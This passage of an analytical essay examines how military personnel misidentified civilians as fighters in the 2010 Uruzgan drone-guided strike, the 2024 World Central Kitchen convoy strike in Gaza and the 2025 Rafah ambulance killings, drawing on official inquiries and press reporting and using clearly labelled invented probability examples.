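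The commander could not check any of these himself because his team had left its video receiver behind. He depended on what the drone's pilot told the controller by radio. The drone crew did not know this, so they did not realise how much their choice of words mattered.

### Hidden weapons

The gunship's sensors showed people only as hot spots, so at about 5:07 the controller asked the Predator crew to look for weapons. The Predator's infrared camera did not help much either. The camera operator said he had only recognised a rifle when somebody moved or fired it, and the pilot said he had been hoping to make one out.

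At 5:29 the pilot asked whether one of the men was holding something across his chest. The camera operator found it odd that the men had cold spots there. The pilot replied that people had lately been wrapping things in their clothes "so you can't PID it" (positively identify it). The camera operator added that a few weeks earlier a crew had watched some men for hours without seeing a rifle, but pictures of the bodies showed that they had been carrying all sorts of things.

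That story supports a modest conclusion. If the camera often misses weapons, then failing to see any proves little. The crew went further and treated the failure as a sign that the men were hiding something, which is a mistake in probability. Before a search, the probability that a group is hostile has to equal the average of what it would be after each possible result, weighted by how likely each result is:

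P(hostile) = P(rifle seen) × P(hostile | rifle seen) + P(no rifle seen) × P(hostile | no rifle seen)

If seeing a rifle would raise the probability that a group is Taliban, then seeing none has to lower it. In an invented example, a crew starts at 50% and would spot a rifle in 60% of Taliban groups and 20% of civilian ones. Spotting a rifle raises the probability to 75%, and finding none lowers it to 33%. If the Taliban hid their rifles so well that the crew would spot one in only 25% of their groups, the figures would be 56% and 48%. Good concealment makes the search almost worthless, but finding no rifle still slightly lowers the probability. It could raise the probability only if Taliban groups showed rifles less often than civilian groups do, and in that case seeing a rifle should have counted in the passengers' favour.

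The crew counted both results against the passengers. Further observation can't correct a belief if no result is allowed to count against it. Later in the morning, when men got out without rifles, the crew supposed that they had left them in the vehicles. The crew took a warm patch in the back of a truck to be "all their guns". The controller asked for evidence of something bigger, such as a mortar, and the pilot answered that they had not seen one "yet". The crew then wondered whether the passengers might be sitting on a dismantled mortar.

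The claim also grew stronger as it passed from one group to another. At 5:34 the screeners, a team of video analysts at an air base in Florida, reported one possible weapon. Two minutes later the special forces headquarters at Kandahar logged a report from the commander that the drone had positively identified 43 to 55 people "carrying weapons". The helicopter crews who took off an hour later understood they were flying to meet trucks with heavy weapons, though the drone crew had never identified any heavy weapons.

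The military's investigators counted three positive identifications of a weapon in more than three and a half hours, and all three may have been of the same object. The pilot first told them of about 200 sightings of long cylindrical objects, then of about 30 weapons, and finally of one or two definite identifications. Holder concludes that the passengers had no weapons at all. Even if all three identifications had been correct, three rifles among several dozen travellers would have been weak evidence of a Taliban force, because rifles are so common in Afghanistan.

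### "Military-aged males" and the reports of children

US forces used the term "military-aged male", or MAM, for a man or older boy whom they judged old enough to fight. The term did not appear in the rules of engagement, but it served as a proxy for "combatant". Holder cites reporting that the military counted dead men in this category as enemies unless evidence showed otherwise. The drone crew had been speaking of "individuals", "passengers" and "guys", but from 5:34 they spoke of MAMs.

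Within two minutes the screeners reported at least one child near an SUV. The camera operator swore and said he didn't think "they have kids out at this hour". When the pilot read that the child was helping the men load the vehicle, he said this meant "he's guilty". He also complained that the screeners were quick to call children but not rifles. The screeners then reported two children, and the pilot told the controller about "two possible children". The screeners had not used the word "possible", according to the printout that an intelligence sergeant later read to the investigators. Soon afterwards the crew thought they saw a scuffle in the back of the pickup. The pilot reported the "potential use of human shields" without consulting the screeners, who had just described a man helping a child into an SUV.

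Children came up again at 7:38, when the pilot relayed a count of 21 military-aged males, no females and two possible children. The controller asked whether they were teenagers or toddlers. The camera operator guessed about 12 years old, the pilot passed on "early teens", and the screeners accepted "adolescents" and then reduced the number from two to one. The controller remarked that a child of 12 or 13 with a weapon was just as dangerous. Neither Holder nor Gregory quotes a message from the screeners that mentions a child with a weapon.

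The soldiers had some reason to think this way. The commander told investigators that boys as young as 12 fought in the Afghan forces alongside his team. But his staff discussed only whether they could lawfully attack the children. The reports of children were also evidence about everyone else in the vehicles, because small children are far more likely to be travelling with family than in a column driving to battle. Captain Brad Cowan, a military lawyer at Kandahar, came closer to this point when he reasoned that, because the video was very poor, anyone who looked like a child on it must be quite young.

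The count of "no females" was weak evidence because the drone's camera had a narrow view and usually followed the pickup, whose passengers were all male. The women and children were in the two SUVs, and the screeners could see those passengers only when they got out.

The crew also treated religious practice as a sign of a threat. At 6:17 the vehicles stopped and the passengers prayed, as devout Muslims do at dawn. Mother Jones (2011) quotes the Los Angeles Times account, in which the camera operator took the prayer as confirmation that these were Taliban, saying "seriously, that's what they do". Holder attributes the remark to the pilot. The lead screener also found the prayer suspicious, because her training had taught her that fighters pray before an attack. Fighters may well do so, but civilians such as farmers and students also pray in the morning.

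### "Tactical manoeuvring" that led away from the village

At 5:03 the controller said he was fairly sure that the rules covered a strike, since the vehicles were showing "tactical maneuvering". He knew nothing about their movement except that they were heading roughly towards Khod. The Predator's pilot, who had overheard him, described "definite tactical movement" in his first reports on the vehicles. He later told investigators that he meant the opposite of the "random manner" in which he would expect normal civilians to move, a standard that would also make civilians driving to a particular place look like soldiers.

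The vehicles then travelled away from the troops they were supposedly about to attack. The distances in the table come from several people's estimates.

| Time | Distance from the troops | What people made of the movement |
|---|---|---|
| 4:54–5:06 | 5–6 km | The controller says the vehicles are "maneuvering on our location" |
| About 5:20 | 7.8 km | He believes the passengers mean to attack but admits that the rules do not yet fit |
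| 6:17–6:27 | 6–7 km | The commander plans to let them come closer before attacking |
| 7:08–7:20 | 11 km | The controller thinks they are either flanking the team or avoiding contact |
| Soon after 8:00 | 12.8 km | He asks to be told "as soon as they turn eastbound" towards Khod |
| 8:46 | About 15 km | The helicopters attack |

The commander thought that two F-15 jets flying over at about 6:50 had alarmed the passengers and made them turn west. But in the transcript, the camera operator had already described them as going "kinda west" at 6:40, which he attributed to the road.

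At 7:08 neither the controller nor the pilot could say whether the vehicles were flanking or leaving. Holder points out that in either case they were assuming the passengers were Taliban. The lead screener followed the route on a digital map and saw the vehicles pass every road they could have taken back towards the troops. She wrote to the drone crew that the vehicles were "too far away from blue forces [the Americans and their allies] to be flanking". The crew's intelligence coordinator replied that the jets had spooked the passengers, and nobody passed her assessment to the controller.

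The pilot defended this as the "most conservative call" because it kept the soldiers on the ground safe. This surprised an officer on the investigating team, who would have used "conservative" to mean holding fire. Because the same word fit both meanings, it was hard to see that the pilot was guarding against a false negative and the officer against a false positive. In a later review, the Air Force sided with the pilot, arguing that he had only reported positions and that the commander had made the judgement about flanking. That is accurate but incomplete, because the commander made the judgement without knowing that a trained analyst disagreed.

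Investigators asked the controller whether the passengers could have done anything to prevent the attack. He answered that they could have "travelled north", but the passengers didn't know that anyone was judging their route. Driving towards the village was taken for an advance and driving west for a flanking move, so only returning home would have looked innocent.

### Two plans for the same vehicles

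Shortly after eight, people at Kandahar began to doubt that the vehicles were an attacking force. Cowan watched the video, asked for the distance and advised that he saw no hostile act or hostile intent. An officer who arranged air support thought the vehicles were now just travelling. Their headquarters chose the cautious option of sending Apache helicopters to stop and search the vehicles.

But Colonel Gus Benton, at a higher headquarters in Bagram, telephoned Kandahar to urge a strike. He later told investigators he did so because the vehicles were getting closer to Khod. An investigator pointed out that a symbol in the corner of the video showed the vehicles heading south-west, and Benton replied that he had missed it.

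The commander in Khod knew nothing of the plan to stop and search the vehicles. He had received newly intercepted messages calling fighters together, and reports from his outer checkpoints that women and children were leaving their villages, which he knew as a sign of a coming attack. He decided that the vehicles were about to complete the encirclement. He said he told Kandahar between 8:20 and 8:30 that he would clear the helicopters to attack. Investigators could not check this because the log they received ended well before then, and an officer at Kandahar insisted he would have stopped the strike if he had known. Staff at Kandahar could reach the commander only by typing a message to the drone crew in Nevada, who would radio the controller, who would ask the commander to switch on his satellite phone.

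The helicopter crews stopped firing when they saw brightly coloured clothing and suspected that women were present. Holder notes that the survivors surrendered at once and did not run, which confused the drone crew. Somebody reported women within six minutes and children within 25.

### The McHale investigation

Major General Timothy McHale led the US military's investigation and interviewed more than 50 people. According to U.S. Forces Afghanistan's *U.S. releases Uruzgan investigation findings* (2010), he concluded that the drone crew had reported inaccurately and had ignored or played down information that the vehicles were anything other than an attacking force. He also found that the command posts had failed to analyse the information they had and to tell the commander that the vehicles were not a threat. The commander had shown "tactical patience" but did not clearly understand who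 was in the vehicles or where they were going. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. report faults drone crew, command posts in Afghan civilian deaths* quotes the report's harsher description of the crew's reporting as "inaccurate and unprofessional". The newspaper also says that the crew led the commander to believe the vehicles held only armed insurgents. In the transcript, however, the pilot twice mentioned possible children, though in a form that was easy to discount.

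McHale recommended that the military stop using the term "military-aged male" because it had come to imply hostility, and General Stanley McChrystal, who commanded US and NATO forces in Afghanistan, agreed. McChrystal reprimanded four officers, including senior battalion and brigade leaders, and admonished two junior officers. A reprimand usually ends an officer's career, according to the Los Angeles Times. McChrystal also ordered changes to training and asked the Air Force to investigate the drone crew. The US Air Force (2010) acknowledged that "mistakes were made" and pointed out that its drones had fired no weapons.

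The death toll remains uncertain. Stars and Stripes' *Report faults drone crews in attack that killed Afghan civilians* gives the US figure as 23 men, while the Afghan cabinet counted 27 people, including four women and a child. Holder says that US investigators could identify only 15 or 16. A surgeon treating survivors was the first to report civilian casualties up the chain of command, about 12 hours after the strike.

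### Were the staff trying to find out who was in the vehicles?

McHale found that the strike was within the rules of engagement, although it went against the intent of McChrystal's 2009 directive to reduce civilian deaths. Holder builds on that finding to argue that the staff wanted to strike from the outset and then worked to meet the criteria that would make a strike lawful. He is a doctoral student who wrote his study for Article 36, a group that campaigns for tighter limits on weapons. In his account, the missing rifles, the children and the turn to the west each threatened one of the criteria, so the staff treated each as an obstacle and never asked whether together they meant that the passengers were civilians.

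According to Holder, the search for lawful grounds to strike gave people an incentive to interpret each ambiguous sight in a way that kept the strike possible. He does not accuse anyone of knowingly describing civilians as fighters. The controller's remark about getting "enough to engage" fits this account well, as does the exchange in which "children" became "adolescents" within two minutes, though nothing had changed on the ground.

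He cautions that the argument rests on a single case, and that no comparable record exists to show whether other crews work the same way. He offers two reasons to suspect that they do. Researchers have found people working towards the letter of the rules in courts, police patrols and other settings. McHale's investigators also treated much of the behaviour as normal, and called the controller "the most mature voice on the radio".

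Holder's claim that nobody considered an innocent explanation is more accurate for the people in the transcript than for everyone involved. The transcript includes the drone crew and the controller, but not the screeners' discussions or the debate at Kandahar. One screener complained to investigators that the crew was trying to convince the screeners that the passengers were hostile. Some people did consider an innocent explanation, but their conclusions never reached the commander.

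McChrystal's remedies suggest instead that the rules were sound and people applied them badly. McHale criticised staff for using "positive identification" to mean spotting a weapon. The rules defined the term as reasonable certainty that the target was legitimate, which is close to the question Holder says was neglected. Cowan applied the same rules to the same video and advised against a strike. States make a broader version of this argument when they oppose new limits on weapons. Belgium, for instance, told a 2019 arms-control meeting that existing law was enough to govern the use of explosive weapons in cities and that the focus should be on good practice.

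McHale's judgment that the strike was within the rules counts against this view. At least one rule, the definition of "imminent", was loose enough to cover vehicles that had been driving away for two hours. Even Cowan, who told investigators that he saw no hostile intent, said the vehicles met the definition of an imminent threat "at all times". The stricter directive did not prevent the strike either. Type Investigations (2013) reports that a 2011 study for the US military found such directives "less than ideally effective".

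Both explanations therefore have some support, and better training in the meaning of positive identification would probably have helped. Holder proposes further rules on particular weapons and tactics. A flat ban on certain strikes would be hard to get around, but his own argument implies that a crew that had already made up its mind would treat a new list of conditions as a formality.

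## Gaza, April 2024: a marked aid convoy taken for Hamas

On the night of 1 April 2024, Israeli drones fired missiles at three cars on the coast road of central Gaza and killed seven people working for World Central Kitchen, a US food charity. The dead were Zomi Frankcom, an Australian; Damian Soból, a Pole; Jacob Flickinger, a US and Canadian citizen; Saifeddin Issam Ayad Abutaha, a Palestinian driver; and John Chapman, James Henderson and James Kirby, British security staff. The team had just escorted eight trucks of food to a warehouse, on a trip the charity had arranged with the Israel Defense Forces (IDF). The brigade that attacked them believed Hamas had hijacked the convoy and Hamas fighters were in the cars.

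The fullest public account is *Special Adviser Public Report on the Government of Israel’s Response*, a report for Australia's foreign ministry (DFAT) that Mark Binskin, a former head of the country's air force, wrote in August 2024. Binskin had no power to compel evidence, but he questioned the head of the Israeli inquiry and watched 90 minutes of unedited drone video without sound. Australia has asked for the audio several times on behalf of Frankcom's family but has not received it, according to its foreign minister, Penny Wong, in InDaily Queensland's *No apology from Israeli ambassador over killed Australian aid worker* (2026). Unlike in the Uruzgan case, outsiders therefore cannot follow what the operators and commanders told one another.

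People made the wrong inference. The head of the Israeli inquiry told Binskin that the brigade had identified the gunmen as Hamas from the drone operators' video alone, and the published findings mention no software that classified the people or the cars.

### The agreed journey and a guard's shot

World Central Kitchen considered a mistaken Israeli attack one of the greatest risks to its staff. It put logos on its cars, preferred not to drive at night and did not let its security staff carry weapons. It left the hired trucks unmarked to make looting less likely. Before a trip, it sent an Israeli liaison office a request listing the task, route, vehicles and people, with their photographs. The office passed the approved details to the army's Southern Command. This exchange, called deconfliction, is meant to prevent attacks on aid work. The office considered the charity a model for other groups.

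The food for this delivery came by sea, and Southern Command's operations order dealt mainly with the jetty. The command distributed the movements of the trucks and escort cars some hours later, in a separate annex. The Israeli inquiry found that the brigade and the drone operator never received these details. Binskin is more cautious and writes of a failure to distribute "and/or" read the documents, so somebody may have received the annex without reading it.

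Loading finished at about 20:30. The convoy then waited for permission to leave because of communication problems and possibly another military operation nearby. Two drones that had been watching a different aid convoy, about 4 km to the east, moved to follow this one. At a charity site called the Welcome Centre, locally hired guards climbed onto the trucks. As the trucks pulled away, a guard on top of the third one fired into the air. The drone operator saw this, and the brigade's fire support commander, a major who later guided the strikes, judged that it fitted a Hamas hijacking.

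The major had some grounds for this. Hamas had hijacked trucks before, according to the inquiry, and the liaison office told Binskin that armed guards on a coordinated convoy were unusual and that it would have refused a request for them. But the brigade probably overestimated how common hijackings were. Officers interviewed in the Irish Examiner's *‘Guilt by association’*, a reprint of a Guardian investigation from September 2026, described a widespread belief that Hamas controlled most aid deliveries, which later analysis showed was false. Hungry civilians and criminal gangs were also mobbing food convoys, so guards had an ordinary reason to fire warning shots.

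The trucks then drove to the charity's own warehouse in Deir al-Balah and unloaded. This should have counted against the hijacking theory, but only someone who knew the plan could see that. In an invented example, a brigade thinks after the shot that a hijacking is 50% likely. Guards take a convoy to its planned warehouse 95% of the time, and hijackers do so 10% of the time. If the brigade knows the plan, the convoy's arrival there lowers the probability of a hijacking to about 10%. A brigade without the plan sees only trucks entering a warehouse, which hijackers might do as readily as guards, so its estimate stays at 50%.

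### The refused request and the three cars

The charity's three cars parked outside the warehouse next to the guards' car. The drone operator saw the man who had fired climb down and join a second armed man. Over the next ten minutes, 15 to 20 people moved around the cars, and the operator counted two to four gunmen among them. The fire support commander and the brigade's chief of staff, reserve colonel Nochi Mendel, classified the gunmen as Hamas. The brigade then asked for permission to strike the escort cars.

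Higher command refused because the cars were too close to the aid trucks. The division commander also ordered no more strikes around humanitarian convoys that night, and the brigade commander passed this on to Mendel. The refusal protected the trucks but left in place the belief that the people around the cars were Hamas. When the cars drove off, the stated reason for sparing them no longer seemed to apply, and the brigade staff decided that the situation had changed and they could now attack. The head of the inquiry called this a misreading of the division commander's order. Any strike in that zone also needed the division commander's approval.

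As people got into the cars, a drone operator reported that one of the charity's drivers was putting a gun into the front of a car. The military recognised the mistake when it studied the video the next morning. Officials said at a briefing that the object was apparently a bag (WVTF, *Israel's military dismisses officers over World Central Kitchen airstrike*, 2024). Mendel maintained in an interview with the Australian broadcaster ABC that the drone's operators had confirmed the armed man before he gave the order (Abushamala, *Israeli commander shows no remorse for Gaza strikes*, 2026). But the operators were looking at the same night video and had already reported gunmen around the cars, so their agreement added little.

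The guards' car then drove north. One drone followed it for about three minutes to another warehouse, where up to four armed men got out and went inside. The brigade did not strike them because it had too little time before they were inside. Their number roughly matched the two to four gunmen counted earlier, which should have suggested that none were riding with the charity. Binskin does not say when this second count was made, so it may have come too late to affect the first strike. When the ABC asked whether the missiles had killed any armed Palestinians, Mendel answered, "Maybe one, or maybe none."

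The charity's cars drove west to the coast and turned south towards their accommodation in Rafah. The strikes began at 23:09. Two people survived in the first car, which was armoured, and got into the second. Two people survived the next missile and got into the third car, which had no armour. A third missile hit that car, and by 23:13 all seven people were dead. The first strike probably killed one of them, the second two and the third four. The military said it had realised its mistake almost at once, but Binskin learned from its personnel that it had found out from social media about an hour later.

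### Logos that the drone's camera did not show

Yoav Har-Even, the retired general who led the Israeli inquiry, said that the drone's camera could not pick up the logos in the dark and called this "a key factor", according to DW's *Israel fires officers over deadly drone attack on aid convoy* (2024). World Central Kitchen (2026) disputes this, saying in an August 2026 statement that the military had "full visual clarity" on clearly marked vehicles throughout the attack. Binskin, who had seen the original video, which was much sharper than the clip the military showed to foreign officials, accepted that the roof markings were not visible. He recommended markers that work both at night and by day. Software that recognises emblems would not have helped, since it cannot find a logo that the camera has not recorded.

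A visible logo might not have saved the convoy. A hijacked car keeps its logo, so a brigade that already suspected a hijacking could have dismissed the marking. Armed groups can also copy a logo. *Armed group posing as aid workers targeted in Israeli strike, Israel says* (Liebermann) describes an Israeli video from August 2025 in which men, several apparently armed, stand around a vehicle with World Central Kitchen's logo on top. The Israeli military said it had killed five of the group. The logo could not show whether the group belonged to the charity, but the Israeli coordination authorities called the charity, and World Central Kitchen (2025) confirmed that neither the vehicle nor the men were its own. The charity's statement does not make clear whether the call came before the strike.

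### Why the charity's answer came too late

While the trucks were still on the road, the brigade's attack cell told the liaison office that it was worried about armed people on the convoy. The office could not reach the convoy directly, so it tried the charity's international contacts and eventually got through to the charity's headquarters in the United States. After several attempts, headquarters used WhatsApp to reach a worker who had gone ahead to the warehouse. The worker replied that the guards had "fake guns", and headquarters told the office that it would deal with the guns after the delivery.

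These messages seem to have continued after the missiles hit the cars, though Binskin could not establish the exact times. The liaison office apparently did not know what the brigade was doing. Headquarters planned to sort the matter out later, which suggests that nobody had warned it of a possible strike, and a complaint about hired guards does not sound urgent. The worker was probably wrong about the fake guns, since one guard had fired a shot. But the reply included the one fact the brigade needed, that the gunmen were working for the convoy.

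The IDF's *Criminal Investigation Decisions Regarding 5 Incidents* (2026) states that military staff spent about half an hour trying to verify with the charity that the people in the cars were not its workers. If so, somebody had considered that they might be aid workers. The staff got no answer, so that possibility was still open when the brigade fired.

The liaison office had approved the trip and knew who was on it. Binskin writes that people who had read the movement plan saw the evening "through a different lens" from the brigade. The same military statement describes this gap in knowledge in two attacks on the medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières. In November 2023, soldiers at a checkpoint did not know that the military had just given a convoy its final approval. The soldiers made the convoy wait, it turned back without permission, and two passengers died after other troops fired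 what the military calls warning shots. In February 2024, troops who shelled a building in Khan Yunis and killed two women lacked the latest information on who used it. They were also behind the building, and the charity's sign was on the front.

Knowing the agreed route would not have been enough for the brigade, because the convoy departed from it. A soldier who had the annex but could not phone the charity might have found the change suspicious. Binskin therefore proposed that aid groups and the liaison office have assured real-time communications and that the military receive the GPS positions of aid vehicles. He conceded that this would require a high degree of trust, but aid groups had little reason to trust the military. By May 2024 Human Rights Watch (2024) had counted at least eight Israeli strikes on aid convoys and premises whose coordinates the groups had supplied. The groups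 received no warning before any of these strikes.

The military told Binskin that it had changed how commanders approve strikes and set up a joint coordination cell with the liaison office. The cell holds daily and weekly meetings with aid groups and does not direct operations. It may help get plans to the right people in advance, but it was not designed to relay messages to a brigade that is about to fire.

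### How suspicion spread from the guards to the aid workers

The Guardian's interviews, which the Irish Examiner carried, explain why a few gunmen were enough to make three cars targets. Israeli officers use the Hebrew word *haflala*, "incrimination", for designating someone a terrorist and so a target. Commanders in the field have wide discretion over it and often explain the local rules to other officers by word of mouth. They can incriminate people by association. Mendel said that the aid workers had "mixed together" with Hamas militants, which he defined as being near them, talking, playing or "hanging out". He answered "Certainly" when asked whether armed men made the whole convoy a target.

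The evidence for both steps of this reasoning was poor. The brigade first took the gunmen for Hamas. An officer familiar with the case said it was common to assume that any armed man in Gaza was Hamas, and that these men had also touched the trucks and acted as if they might take them over, though guards also touch the trucks they protect. The Guardian reported that the assumption later proved groundless, but Binskin could not rule out that the charity had unknowingly hired guards from a firm with links to Hamas. The charity has called Mendel's allegations of such links false and outrageous.

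The second step was to assume that everyone near the gunmen was also Hamas. Even if the guards had belonged to Hamas, standing beside them for ten minutes was very weak evidence that the others did, because aid workers under guard would have been almost as likely as fighters to stand there. A senior officer who worked on the first Israeli inquiry objected that "you can't incriminate 20 people if there's one armed".

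Mendel also said that the army had praised his unit for earlier strikes on what it took to be Hamas attempts to seize aid. He saw no real difference between those strikes and this one, except that foreigners had died. He has an interest in presenting his decision as normal, but if he is right about the praise, the earlier strikes would have strengthened the brigade's belief that Hamas was hijacking aid, whether or not the people killed were hijackers. In Kabul, reporters and the victims' family exposed the false assessment, but it is unclear whether anyone outside the army checked the earlier strikes in Gaza.

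### Firing on the survivors

The brigade then came to suspect the other cars in turn. Brigadier General Oren Solomon, who managed battles for the army's Gaza Division, agreed that the brigade had been wrong about an armed man in one of the cars. But he told the Guardian that the other strikes followed from the rules once it had made that mistake. He said that if he had identified a vehicle as Hamas and someone escaped from it into another, the people in the second vehicle would be killed too.

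Treating a car as hostile because survivors of a strike ran to it removes the chance to discover a mistake. Suppose an operator wrongly sees a gun going into 5% of innocent cars (an invented figure). If the operator assesses three innocent cars separately and the errors are independent, all three will be wrongly judged hostile about once in 8,000 cases. If suspicion follows the survivors to the next car, a single error can be enough to condemn all three, and the chance of at least one error among three cars is about one in seven. Almost anyone would run to the nearest colleague after a missile strike, so doing so doesn't help identify who is running.

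Contrary to Solomon's view of the rules, the official inquiry found that the brigade had violated procedure by not identifying its targets again before the second and third strikes. Binskin attributes six of the seven deaths to that violation. The senior officer from the inquiry thought that the mistaken sighting could have justified the first strike, but that the brigade no longer knew whom it was striking once two unarmed people got out.

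Another officer guessed that commanders in the same position would have fired the first missile 99% of the time, the second 90% and the third 80%. These figures are only an impression, but they cast doubt on army briefings that have portrayed Mendel as a rogue commander. If most officers would have fired all three missiles, they either did not know the procedure or did not think it applied to people they had already incriminated.

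### Mistake or direct attack

The charity's founder, the chef José Andrés, said at the time that the military had targeted the convoy "systematically, car by car", according to Jewish Telegraphic Agency's *Israel slammed for closing probe into killing of seven World Central Kitchen* (2026). The charity called the strike a direct attack. Andrés still holds that the military knew everything about the charity's operations in real time. In *José Andrés’ New Message on the IDF Strike* (2026), he adds that there were clear orders not to fire on the charity's people, and asks for the release of all the video and audio.

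The IDF's *Conclusion of the Investigation Into the Incident* (2024), published four days after the strike, describes a "grave mistake" by people convinced they were attacking armed Hamas operatives. The military dismissed Mendel and the fire support commander from their posts and reprimanded the commanders of the brigade, the division and Southern Command.

Binskin concluded that the attack was not knowingly directed at the charity, but much of what Andrés says is true of the military as a whole. The liaison office knew the plan, a senior commander had been at the jetty that day, and the division commander had told the brigade to leave humanitarian convoys alone. There is much less evidence that the brigade itself knew whose cars it was attacking, and the missing audio could strengthen or weaken that evidence.

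Mendel's motive is also in question. He reportedly signed an open letter in January 2024 calling for restrictions on aid to Gaza, and Binskin left this for the military's lawyers to consider. Mendel's later interviews complicate the official account more than the letter does. He told the Guardian that the dead "were not innocent because they were connected to Hamas", that crushing Hamas's ability to govern was part of his mission, and that he would do the same again. In *Israeli Commander Says He's "Not Sorry" For Ordering WCK Strike* (Zhang, 2026), he again says he is not sorry. Someone who saw the attack purely as mistaken identity would presumably regret it on learning who was in the cars. His words suggest that he would have treated the convoy as a target because of its contact with armed men, even if he had recognised it. If so, better markings and a better-distributed plan might not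 have stopped him. However, he gave these interviews long after losing his post, and he may have been defending his reputation more than recalling what he thought that night.

### The decision not to open a criminal investigation

On 19 August 2026 the military announced that it would not open a criminal investigation. The Military Advocate General, its chief lawyer, had stepped aside because of a past professional acquaintance with someone involved, so the Chief Military Prosecutor made the decision. He found "serious failures" in the process that led the brigade to believe Hamas was in the cars, but no reasonable suspicion of criminal misconduct. The military cited the sequence of suspicious signs and the operational circumstances as a whole. In the same announcement, it ordered criminal investigations into two other cases, including the shooting of ambulance crews near Rafah in March 2025.

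The military's account of the strike had changed in the meantime.

| | IDF, April 2024 | Binskin, August 2024 | IDF, August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Why the brigade thought fighters were in the cars | A commander assumed that the gunmen had got in | An operator mistook an object that a driver put in a car for a gun | Troops mistook several people who got in for armed men |
| The armed guards | Two gunmen seen, with no mention that they were guards | Not part of the agreed plan, and how they came to be armed may never be known | Hired by the charity because the convoy left late |
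| The cars' route | Not mentioned | Played no part in the decision | One of the reasons for the strike |
| Breach of procedure | Serious violation in the strikes on all three cars | Violation in the second and third strikes | Not mentioned |

The new emphasis on the route is hard to accept. The head of the inquiry told Binskin that the military discovered the change of route only later, and Binskin found that the brigade had decided to attack the cars before they turned south. If the brigade did not know the agreed route, it could not have noticed that the cars had left it. As in Kabul, the other suspicious signs were closely related. The shot, the gunmen near the cars and the armed men on the trucks all followed from the charity's use of armed guards, so they should not have counted as separate evidence of a hijacking.

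The omission of any breach of procedure matters more for the legal outcome. Binskin had explained that Israel has no general war crimes legislation and prosecutes battlefield conduct under ordinary criminal law and military law. Soldiers might therefore be charged with disobeying orders even if the evidence did not support a charge of unlawful killing. He compared this with the US attack on a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, which ended in administrative and disciplinary sanctions. The prosecutor's decision may be defensible for the first missile, which followed a sincere misidentification. But the military had called the strikes a serious violation of orders, and the 2026 statement does not explain why firing on the second and third cars raised no suspicion of an offence.

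Within days of the attack, international law professor Guilfoyle (2024) argued in *The Strike on the World Central Kitchen Convoy as a War Crime* that it was almost certainly a war crime, even if the military really had misidentified the convoy. Israel's Foreign Ministry replied to critics of the 2026 decision that independent prosecutors had made it on strictly professional and legal grounds (quoted in JNS, *Senior House Democrat*).

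Britain, Canada and Australia called the decision "shameful" and "both too little and too late", according to The Irish Times' *UK, Australia and Canada criticise Israel over Gaza aid convoy killings decision* (2026). Frankcom's relatives objected to an internal process that had ended in a short statement. Binskin had recommended that Australia press for public disclosure of the decision and its reasoning, and had suggested an apology and compensation to the families. The head of the Israeli military apologised publicly in April 2024, but the families did not consider it a proper apology. In August 2026 Israel's ambassador to Australia expressed sorrow but declined to apologise on Israel's behalf, because an apology might imply criminal responsibility.

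Two foreign inquiries could still produce evidence. A British inquest into the deaths of the three security men opened in 2024 and was adjourned to await the outcome in Israel. Prosecutors in Przemyśl, Soból's home town, are conducting their own investigation, according to the Polish Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *MFA statement* (2026).

### The Anera convoy and the van in Gaza City

In August 2024, five months after the World Central Kitchen strike, an Israeli missile hit the lead vehicle of a convoy taking medicine and fuel to a hospital in Rafah. According to HotNews' *Israelul a executat un atac aerian mortal asupra unui convoi umanitar*, which follows the Guardian's reporting, the US aid group Anera had organised the convoy, and the Israeli military confirmed that it had approved the route. The military said that armed men had seized the lead vehicle on the way and that it had checked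 whether it could hit them precisely. Anera said that the dead were employees of its transport company. Unconfirmed reports put their number at five.

The military again explained its attack as a response to a hijacking, but this time it hit one vehicle and let the rest go on to the hospital. Anera's only staff member in the convoy was unhurt. The two accounts conflict over who was in the lead vehicle, though both could be partly true if the transport company's men were armed, as World Central Kitchen's guards had been. It is unclear from the published statements whether they were, or what the drone crew saw that distinguished a hijacking from a change of passengers.

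A strike on 21 November 2026 killed three men in a van in Gaza City. A witness told Reuters that the van had been about to stop and give food and drink to children (Khaleej Times, *Israeli strike kills three in vehicle distributing aid in Gaza, witnesses say*, 2026). Meals of cooked rice lay scattered around the van, and papers inside had World Central Kitchen's logo. The military said that the van was unmarked and that the men were operatives of Palestinian Islamic Jihad, an armed group, who were taking food and supplies to other fighters (The Times of Israel, *Israeli strike in Gaza City kills 3*, 2026). One had worked for an international aid group, which dismissed him after the military passed on information about his membership.

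World Central Kitchen said the van had no connection with it, so the charity and the military agree on the point disputed in the first reports. The logo on the papers shows at most where some of the contents came from. It is still disputed who the three men were and who was going to eat the food. The food itself is poor evidence on either question, since fighters and children both need it. The military's case depends on its intelligence about the men. On the day of the strike, the military said it would give further details later.

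## Rafah, March 2025: ambulances taken for Hamas vehicles

Before dawn on 23 March 2025, Israeli soldiers lying in ambush near Rafah, in southern Gaza, fired on an ambulance, then a convoy of ambulances and a fire engine, and then a United Nations pickup. They killed fifteen people: eight Palestine Red Crescent Society medics, six members of Civil Defence (the rescue service of Gaza's Hamas-run government), and Kamal Shahtout, who worked for UNRWA, the UN agency for Palestinian refugees. In the public accounts, soldiers and drone operators made every judgement, and there is no mention of software classifying the vehicles.

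Yoav Har-Even, who had also investigated the World Central Kitchen strike, led the military's inquiry. *Admitting 'errors,' IDF fires officer over killing of 15 rescue workers* (Fabian, 2025) gives the fullest version of the inquiry's timeline.

| Time | What the troops saw or heard | What they took it for | What it was |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3:57 | A vehicle with flashing lights | A Hamas police car | An ambulance on its way to an airstrike |
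| From 5:06 | A drone alert about a convoy, which then stops close by | Hamas reinforcements | Four ambulances and a fire engine, looking for the first crew |
| 5:18 | A labelled UN pickup | A UN vehicle | A UN vehicle |

The IDF's *Summary of the Examination Into the Incident Involving Rescue Teams and Vehicles* (2025) attributes the first two shootings to an "operational misunderstanding" and the third to a breach of orders.

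### The first ambulance

The soldiers, from the Golani Brigade's reconnaissance unit, had set their ambush at about 2:30 on a road out of Tel al-Sultan, a district the army was about to encircle. According to Israel National News, they saw blue and red lights blinking on the first vehicle and took it for a Hamas police car. Ambulances also have such lights, and they had reason to be on the road so soon after the airstrike.

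The soldiers could have discovered their mistake when they walked up to the vehicle. They found two men dead and a third, the volunteer paramedic Munther Abed, alive. All three wore Red Crescent uniforms or insignia, according to *Israeli Executions of Palestinian Aid Workers and Efforts to Conceal Evidence* (2026), a reconstruction by the research groups Earshot and Forensic Architecture from recordings, a 3D model of the site and interviews with both survivors. Abed recalled that the gunfire had knocked out the lights and the engine, so the vehicle may have been dark when the soldiers approached. Even so, the military has not publicly explained how they could stand beside an ambulance and its crew and still believe they had stopped a police car.

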